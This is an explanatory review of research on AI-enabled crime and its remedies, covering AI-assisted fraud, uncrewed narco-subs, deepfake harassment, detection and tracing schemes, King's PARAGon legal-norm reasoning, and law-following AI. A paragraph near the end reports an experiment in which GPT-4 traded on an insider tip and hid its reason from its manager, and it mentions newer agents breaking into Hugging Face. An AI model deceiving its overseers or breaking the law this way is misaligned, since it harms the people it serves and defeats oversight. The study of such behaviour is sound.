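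These figures depend on what victims noticed and reported. Somebody who loses money to a well-written email can't tell whether a language model wrote it, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the FBI said the AI figures might be too low. But a complaint that mentions AI isn't necessarily an AI crime in King and colleagues' sense, because the scammer might have succeeded without AI. The figures show that criminals use AI in fraud on a large scale, which King and colleagues could only predict, but they don't measure how much fraud AI has added.

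### Long-term manipulation by chatbots

King and colleagues thought chatbots were too poor at conversation to keep up a long deception, so they suggested that bots would contact huge numbers of people to find the susceptible ones. A human criminal would then take over, perhaps with a bot's help.

Their reason for doubt no longer applies, because current language models can hold long, fluent conversations and keep track of what a person told them earlier. A criminal no longer needs to take over just because the bot can't produce a sensible reply.

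It is harder to say how often criminals use software to carry out the whole deception. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that they are often long-term cons. But in these cases AI may have supplied only a fake photograph or celebrity endorsement while a person wrote the messages. The phishing experiments don't show how often software runs the whole scam either, because they end when the target first clicks.

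### Drug smuggling without a crew

King and colleagues expected traffickers to use uncrewed submarines because a captured crew can lead the police to their employers. Between 2000 and 2016, prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, won more than 500 cases against smugglers who used crewed submarines, with an average sentence of ten years.

In July 2025 the Colombian navy announced that it had seized an uncrewed vessel designed to travel mostly below the surface. CBS News' *Drone "narco sub" — equipped with Starlink antenna — seized for the first time* (2025) reported that the vessel belonged to the Gulf Clan, Colombia's largest drug trafficking group, and could carry 1.5 tons of cocaine. It was empty, and the navy believed the traffickers were testing it.

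RUSI's *Uncrewed and Under the Radar*, a commentary from the London defence think tank, puts the vessel's range at 500 to 800 nautical miles, enough to reach Central America. It also explains why traffickers might want such vessels even if the police never caught anyone. Removing a crew of three frees about 240 kg for cocaine, which would sell for around $7 million wholesale in the United States, while the equipment for steering without a crew costs no more than about $50,000.

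The vessel may not have used any AI. It carried two Starlink satellite antennas and two cameras, which suggests that someone could steer it from shore. RUSI says that such vessels can also follow a preprogrammed route, but this requires little more than an autopilot. Under King and colleagues' definition, remote control would rule out AI crime.

Remote control also gives investigators something to trace. Tom's Hardware's *Starlink-powered drone narco-sub intercepted by Colombian Navy* points out that every Starlink dish is tied to an account, so investigators might identify the customer if the company cooperates. More capable AI would make attribution harder, because a vessel that could navigate without a satellite link would not leave this clue.

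RUSI knew of no case in which the authorities had intercepted an autonomous vessel loaded with drugs, but warned that traffickers may already be using such vessels regularly. Traffickers also still use crewed vessels. CBS News' *Suspected "narco sub" intercepted in Atlantic Ocean but no drugs found* reports that the French navy stopped one in November 2026. It carried no drugs, but the authorities could still arrest two people.

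The review also raised the possibility that bots could sell drugs. Kerr and Bornfreund had asked whether chatbots could start private conversations with huge numbers of people and offer drugs to children. Researchers had already found Twitter advertisements for opioids sold without a prescription, but these advertisements are not evidence that bots sell drugs.

### Harassment and synthetic sexual images

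A harasser can use bots to send someone hateful messages, or to make hostility look more widespread than it is. Bots can do the latter without writing anything, by reposting and liking other people's attacks or voting in online polls. King and colleagues noted that courts would have to distinguish such conduct from free speech, and each like or repost may be lawful by itself.

King and his coauthors also foresaw harassment with synthetic videos, now usually called deepfakes. The software they described trains a neural network on videos of one person, then generates that person's face to replace someone else's in another video. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron had pointed out that many of these videos were pornographic.

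Harassment law is poorly suited to fake intimate videos, because it requires repeated conduct and a single video can do great damage. Legislators have since created more specific offences. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate image of someone, real or fake, without their consent. Sharing it once is enough, and the basic offence doesn't require an intention to cause distress. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences for creating such an image of an adult or asking someone else to create it.

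In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images without consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal duty is useful because a victim can get a video taken down without knowing who made it, although copies may remain on sites that ignore the law.

### Human-like machines and sexual offences

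One of the two concerns that King and colleagues put under "psychology" is that AI can gain a victim's trust. In early experiments by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, people told a simple chatbot surprisingly personal things. The fraud experiments give good reason to take this concern seriously, but King and colleagues found no proposed remedy in the literature.

The only remedies King and colleagues found addressed a more doubtful concern, that human-like chatbots and sex robots might encourage sexual offences. The philosopher John Danaher defines a sex robot as one that has a human form, can move and has some degree of AI. Critics feared that a user who acted out a rape with one would become desensitised or want to commit a real offence. King and colleagues found no evidence that anyone was selling robots designed for that purpose.

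One argument for the critics' view is that if extreme pornography encourages sexual assault, a robot that simulates a victim should do so even more. But Ferguson and Hartley reviewed the research on pornography and concluded that the evidence did not support a link with increased sexual assault. This undermines the argument but does not show that the robots are harmless, since a robot, unlike a film, responds to its user. Danaher accepted that sex robots might increase offences, reduce them or make no difference, and others have argued that the robots could be therapeutic.

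Some authors wanted to ban or restrict human-like machines, or at least those that let people simulate crimes. One proposal was to stop giving chatbots an apparent gender or ethnicity. Danaher considered laws that would express society's intolerance of simulated rape, and suggested these laws might target suppliers rather than users, as drug laws do in many countries.

Others wanted to keep human-like machines and make them resist abuse. Veletsianos and colleagues, who studied how teenagers talked to a female teaching chatbot, recommended programming such agents to prevent or curtail abuse. The robot ethicist Kate Darling argued that this would counter desensitisation while preserving the machines' benefits as companions. This remedy is incompatible with a legal ban on human-like machines, which would rule out machines that object to abuse as a person would.

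A chatbot can resist a user simply by ending the conversation. Resistance is riskier for a sex robot. If the user can carry on after the robot objects, the designers have built the simulation that critics fear, so the robot would have to shut down. A general ban on human-like machines seems excessive because the evidence of harm is so weak, and it would do little about frauds in which the AI imitates a particular person.

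### Detecting and tracing offenders

Besides simulation, King and colleagues found three proposals for monitoring AI crime. One was to build predictors from knowledge of a particular offence. A general classifier relies on features that offenders can learn to avoid, whereas a specialist in company fraud might check whether managers would gain from fraud and whether the company has an audit committee. Such features are harder to disguise than wording. Many honest companies share them, however, so investigators can use them to decide where to look first but not to establish guilt.

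General classifiers may also be better than King and colleagues expected. Heiding and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect suspicious emails, and it flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. At that rate, an office that receives 1,000 legitimate emails a day would get 150 false alarms.

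Another proposal was to make the tools criminals use traceable. Manufacturers could mark the parts of underwater vehicles, and software companies could put an identifying mark in what their programs produce. Adobe put a watermark, a hidden signal, in the audio from its voice software. A watermark identifies the software, but it can identify the user only if the company also keeps customer records. Criminals can also choose tools without watermarks. Czybik and colleagues assumed that a careful attacker would run freely available models on private computers, where no AI company could record the requests.

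The third proposal, from the management scholar Ben van Lier, was that systems exchange information about conduct that affects them both. King and colleagues illustrated it with a pump-and-dump scheme, in which someone buys a cheap share, promotes it with false claims, and sells when the price rises. In one case they cited, a network of social bots spread disinformation about an obscure company, and its shares rose from less than $0.10 to more than $20 in a few weeks. Such posts may not persuade many human traders, but some trading programs buy and sell according to the mood on social media.

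Suppose that hundreds of new accounts begin to praise the same obscure share. Van Lier's exchange would have four steps:

1. The social media company selects the posts as relevant to the stock market.
2. It sends them to the exchange where the share trades.
3. The exchange compares them with its own records and finds that one trader bought a large holding just before the posts began and is now selling it.
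4. The exchange tells the social media company that the posts appear to be part of a pump-and-dump scheme, and the company acts against the accounts.

Neither company could easily have reached this conclusion alone, because expressing enthusiasm for a share and selling at a profit are each legal. The feedback in the last step would also help the social media company recognise similar posts in future.

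The exchange would still have to show that the trader controlled the accounts, because the trader may have bought early by luck and the praise may come from real enthusiasts. A social media company would also have no obvious reason to pay to protect somebody else's market unless the law required it.

King and colleagues suggested the same procedure for cloned profiles. Twitter would tell Facebook about each new profile, Facebook would ask its user of the same name whether the new profile was genuine, and Twitter would act on the answer. This would protect people who don't use Twitter and so can't report a clone there. But Twitter would have to give a competitor details of every new user, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

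## Building legal and ethical rules into AI systems

Designers can try to make software follow rules from the outset, whereas detection starts only once an offence is under way. King worked on the logic of such rules before he studied AI crime.

King's dissertation is about institutions, by which he meant sets of rules, such as a statute or a contract, rather than organisations. Some of these rules are norms, which state what an agent must, may or must not do. But a computer can't apply a ban on unfair data processing unless other rules define which events count as unfair data processing. King wrote these other rules using a formula from the philosopher John Searle, "A counts as B in context C". For example, a piece of paper with certain symbols counts as money in the European Union. A player can physically push a pawn backwards, but this doesn't count as a move in chess.

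Counts-as rules ("A counts as B") can form chains, in which the B of one rule is the A of the next. They let legislators write one norm about an abstract idea, such as privacy, instead of a separate norm for every act that might infringe it.

### Checking a data retention law

King called his framework PARAGon. It deals with laws that govern other laws, and its main example has three levels:

- the UK's Data Retention Regulations of 2009, which made phone and internet companies keep metadata, such as the time and place of a call, for 12 months;
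- the EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006, which required member states to pass such laws, with a retention period of between six months and two years;
- the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy and personal data.

King wrote an obligation as obl(aim, deadline). The British duty becomes obl(store metadata, now). The directive addresses governments, so its duty contains another, written obl(obl(store metadata, now), now). This means the government must immediately oblige companies to store the metadata immediately.

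The program needs the three sets of rules, a list of which set governs which, and a sequence of events. In King's sequence, a woman called Ada uses the internet, her provider stores her metadata, and a law enforcement officer asks for it. Ada then consents to her data being processed, uses the internet again, and the provider stores her metadata again.

The program found that the British regulations complied with the directive. They banned deletion before 12 months and required it by month 13, which counts as keeping the data for between six and 24 months. The conflict appeared one level up, between the directive and the Charter:

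1. The directive requires the UK to oblige Ada's provider to store her metadata.
2. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data.
3. Storing personal data counts as non-consensual processing if the person has not consented, and Ada has not.
4. The directive therefore requires the UK to oblige non-consensual processing.
5. Obliging non-consensual processing counts as unfair data processing.
6. The Charter prohibits unfair data processing, so the program reports a violation.

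The counts-as rules in steps 2 and 3 are about acts, but the conclusion in step 4 is about an obligation. In King's framework, if one act counts as another, a duty to do the first automatically counts as a duty to do the second. The program can therefore find a fault in the law itself, whether or not any company obeys it.

By the time Ada goes online again, she has consented, so step 3 no longer applies and the directive no longer causes unfair processing. The directive still violates three other prohibitions. It disrespects privacy, leaves data unprotected because nobody has anonymised it, and escapes independent control because it doesn't forbid companies to store the data outside the EU.

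The European Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014, and King treated the matching result as support for his framework. The support is weak because he took several of the counts-as rules from the court's own judgment. His rules also leave out proportionality, the central step in the court's reasoning. The court accepted that retained data could help fight serious crime, but held that the directive interfered with people's rights more than necessary. Under King's rules, any obligation to store personal data disrespects privacy, so a much narrower law would also fail.

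King proved that his program gives the same answers as his mathematical definitions. The proof shows that the program reasons correctly from the rules it receives, but not that those rules faithfully represent the law. He acknowledged that the results can depend heavily on how someone represents the law.

### Repairing and changing the rules

PARAGon can also suggest repairs. King demonstrated this on an invented phone app that collects sound recordings from its users, and on a set of partly real, partly invented government rules that limit what the app may demand. The app's rules broke the government's by fining users just for entering a new street, making children share their location, and forbidding users to switch off the microphone even in private places.

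The program tries adding, deleting and changing rules, and keeps the versions that remove the violations for a given sequence of events. It then chooses the one that changes the fewest consequences, on the assumption that the designer wanted the rest. It deleted the rule behind the mistaken fines and exempted children from sharing their location. For the microphone, it added two rules rather than taking the simplest option of deleting the ban. One lifted the ban when a user entered a private place and the other restored it when the user left, so the app could go on recording everywhere else.

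To keep the search manageable, the program considers only some of the possible changes, and King had to repair one problem at a time. He also left out the step from concrete to abstract norms, so the program could not have repaired the data retention directive.

A repair has no effect until somebody with the power to change the rules adopts it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the rules that confer this power secondary rules, and King wrote them as counts-as rules too. For example, a vote in parliament counts as changing a law. Such rules are difficult to apply to retroactive changes, because a retroactive change may alter the conditions under which legislators made it. Under King's mathematical definition, a change is valid only if the conditions for making it still hold when the new rule is applied to the past. Suppose a parliament votes to abolish its own power to abolish rules,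 with effect from last year. If the change succeeded, parliament would have had no power to make it, so under King's definition the vote has no effect.

King also tested the definition on a British tax change that applied to past years. He added a condition based on the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids states to punish people for acts that were not criminal at the time. Under this condition, the government could not validly impose a rule making people owe tax for a period when they had owed none. This translation into rules is also doubtful, because owing tax is not a crime.

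### Contracts and commitments between agents

The same compliance check can work on private contracts. In a simulation, King gave phone owners a way to state which contracts their phones may accept. Ada, now in a different role, wants Bertrand's phone to collect rainfall data in a square. Her contract forbids him to turn off the sensors or leave before the phone has finished. Bertrand's policy demands payment, freedom of movement, and the right to turn off the sensors when the battery is low. The program compares the two and rejects the contract. It can't negotiate, so it rejects any contract with even one clause that conflicts with the owner's policy.

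Once two agents have agreed on something, they also need to know when each must act. *Tosca* (2017), by King, Günay and colleagues, addresses this problem for agents that share no database and learn about events only through messages. In its example, a merchant commits to ship goods within five time units after the customer pays. If the customer pays the merchant directly, the merchant knows from the payment that the goods are due. But if the customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until delivery, the customer expects the goods to be shipped while the merchant doesn't know they are due.

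Tosca takes the commitments and existing messages as input and generates the additional messages the agents need. Here the customer forwards news of the payment to the merchant. The general aim is that whenever one party believes the other owes it something, the other can reach the same conclusion. This prevents breaches caused by ignorance, but a merchant who knows the goods are due can still keep them.

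### Regulation and regimentation

A merchant can break a commitment because the rules only regulate, which means they penalize a breach but leave it possible. Regimentation makes the breach impossible. For example, a railway can fine passengers without tickets, which is regulation, or install barriers to keep them out, which is regimentation.

King's dissertation favours regulation over barriers that prevent rule-breaking, because regulation preserves the agents' autonomy. King also argued on practical grounds that designers can't always build a barrier, especially when other people wrote the agents, and that an agent sometimes ought to break a rule, as when a driver speeds in an emergency.

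In the AI crime paper, King and colleagues considered regimentation as a remedy for emergence. Lawmakers can limit how much autonomy an artificial agent has or where it may operate. Germany, for example, created zones where companies could test self-driving cars with limited autonomy while the authorities gathered evidence. If lawmakers allow more autonomy, they could require developers to add a run-time compliance layer, which is software that holds legal rules in a form a machine can apply and, before the agent acts, removes any plan that would break them. A layer for a whole group of agents could also block plans that are harmless individually but unlawful in combination.

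The paper also reports the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt's objection that computer code can constrain people much as law does, but without letting them contest its application in court. A driver fined for speeding on the way to hospital can ask a judge to consider the emergency. If the car's software prevents speeding, the driver may reach the hospital too late and has no chance to make that case.

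The objection is weaker when the layer controls only a company's trading program, since nobody needs the freedom to place deceptive orders. But traders also cancel orders for honest reasons, and spoofing is unlawful because of the intention behind it. A compliance layer would have to infer that intention from order patterns, and would sometimes block lawful trades. A trader would then need a record of the decision and a way to appeal it.

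### AI agents that follow the law

Such compliance layers require someone to translate the law into code first. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that this is no longer necessary, because language models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should serve the people they work for but refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They would place legal duties directly on the agents, which would not require giving the agents the rights of a person.

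They are partly concerned about political leaders who want to break the law. Such leaders usually need help from subordinates, some of whom may refuse. Obedient AI agents would remove this check, while law-following agents would preserve it.

A language model can handle vague terms and unexpected exceptions better than a fixed set of counts-as rules, but it is less predictable. King's program always draws the same conclusion from the same rules and facts, and a lawyer can inspect each step. A language model may answer differently when someone rewords the question, and its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision. Hildebrandt's objection also remains, although a user whose agent merely refuses to help can still act without it and defend the act in court.

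An agent that knows a rule may still break it. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The model received an inside tip about a merger and often traded on it, even though it knew that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. Explicit prohibitions made this less common but did not eliminate it. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often current agents break the law, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that much newer ones still can.

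### Designing AI for social good

A lawful AI system may still be useless or harmful. In *How to Design AI for Social Good* (2020), Floridi, Cowls, King and Taddeo asked what designers should do beyond obeying the law. They defined AI for social good as AI designed, developed and deployed in ways that prevent, reduce or solve problems harming human life or the natural world, or that enable socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments.

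They studied 27 projects, treated seven as especially representative, and derived seven factors they considered essential, each with a best practice.

| Factor | Best practice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | Set requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and test in stages, from the laboratory to the outside world | Planning patrols against poachers |
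| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Don't let indicators that aren't causes skew decisions; where appropriate, limit knowledge of how inputs affect outputs | Detecting fraud in company accounts |
| Interventions suited to the receiver | Consult users, and let them ignore or change what the system suggests | Prompting people with cognitive disabilities during daily tasks |
| Explanations suited to the receiver, and transparent purposes | Explain the system at a level that suits the audience, and make its goal known | Choosing which homeless young people should spread information about HIV |
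| Privacy and consent | Respect the limits of the consent that people gave for the use of their data | Monitoring hand hygiene in hospitals with depth images instead of ordinary video |
| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant variables and their proxies, unless inclusion or safety requires them | Predicting crime from biased police records |
| Human-friendly semanticisation | Leave people room to give meaning to things themselves | Reminding a patient with Alzheimer's disease to take medicine, so that the carer has more time for conversation |

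The cases illustrate the factors but don't test them. To show that the factors make projects succeed, someone would have to compare projects that followed them with similar projects that did not.

Two factors bear most directly on crime. The first, in the top row of the table, is that designers should state requirements that a test could disprove, such as "the car stops for a pedestrian at night" rather than "the car is safe". Passing the test doesn't prove that the car will always stop, so designers should also release the system gradually. In the German test zones, for example, manufacturers can try more autonomy after a car has proved reliable with less. Gradual release also limits the damage from emergent behaviour. If Microsoft had first tried Tay on a small group that included hostile users, it might have discovered the problem before Tay abused anyone in public.

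Staged testing is less useful against people who adapt to a system after its release, which is the problem of manipulated predictors. If software looks for fraud by examining certain ratios in a company's accounts, executives who learn which ratios matter can adjust them and continue the fraud. The software then misses the fraud, and investigators who trust it may look elsewhere. The same can happen without any crime. If a school uses attendance to predict which pupils will fail, teachers may improve attendance without improving anyone's learning.

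Floridi and his co-authors propose secrecy as part of their remedy, but this conflicts with their demand for explanation. A company that the software wrongly flags needs to know why, but a dishonest company could use such an explanation to learn what to change. Secrecy also makes decisions harder to contest, which was Hildebrandt's complaint about code. King's dissertation had treated openness as an advantage, because lawmakers, judges and citizens who share the same rules can predict the same result.

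Designers can reduce the conflict by giving different people different explanations. An accused company could learn which entries in its accounts raised suspicion, while only a court or auditor would see the whole model. Designers can also base the model on causes of fraud where possible. If executives can lower their fraud score only by introducing real checks on their own conduct, publishing that part of the model does little harm. But many useful indicators of fraud are not causes, and dropping them would make detection less accurate.

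Other researchers have tried to make the seven factors easier to apply. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) combined them with value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology from the start. They used the factors as a step between broad values and specific technical requirements. They also wanted designers to promote the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Designers should keep monitoring systems after release, they argued, because a system that learns may no longer reflect the values its designers intended. Cowls, Tsamados, Taddeo and Floridi (2021) used the same goals as a benchmark in *A definition, benchmark and database of AI for social good initiatives*.

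The UN goals make "socially preferable" less vague, but people still disagree about which goals matter most and how to reach them. Ben Green raised this difficulty in *"Good" isn't good enough* (2019), which criticised data scientists for treating the meaning of social good as obvious. Green argued that data science projects for social good involve political choices, and that a technical improvement can strengthen an institution that needs more fundamental reform. He wrote before the seven factors were published, but his criticism applies to them. The fairness factor requires designers of crime-prediction software to remove bias from their data, but not to consider whether a neighbourhood needs more police or better housing. Consulting the people affected, as another factor requires, could raise that question, but the designers and their clients would still decide what to do with the answer.
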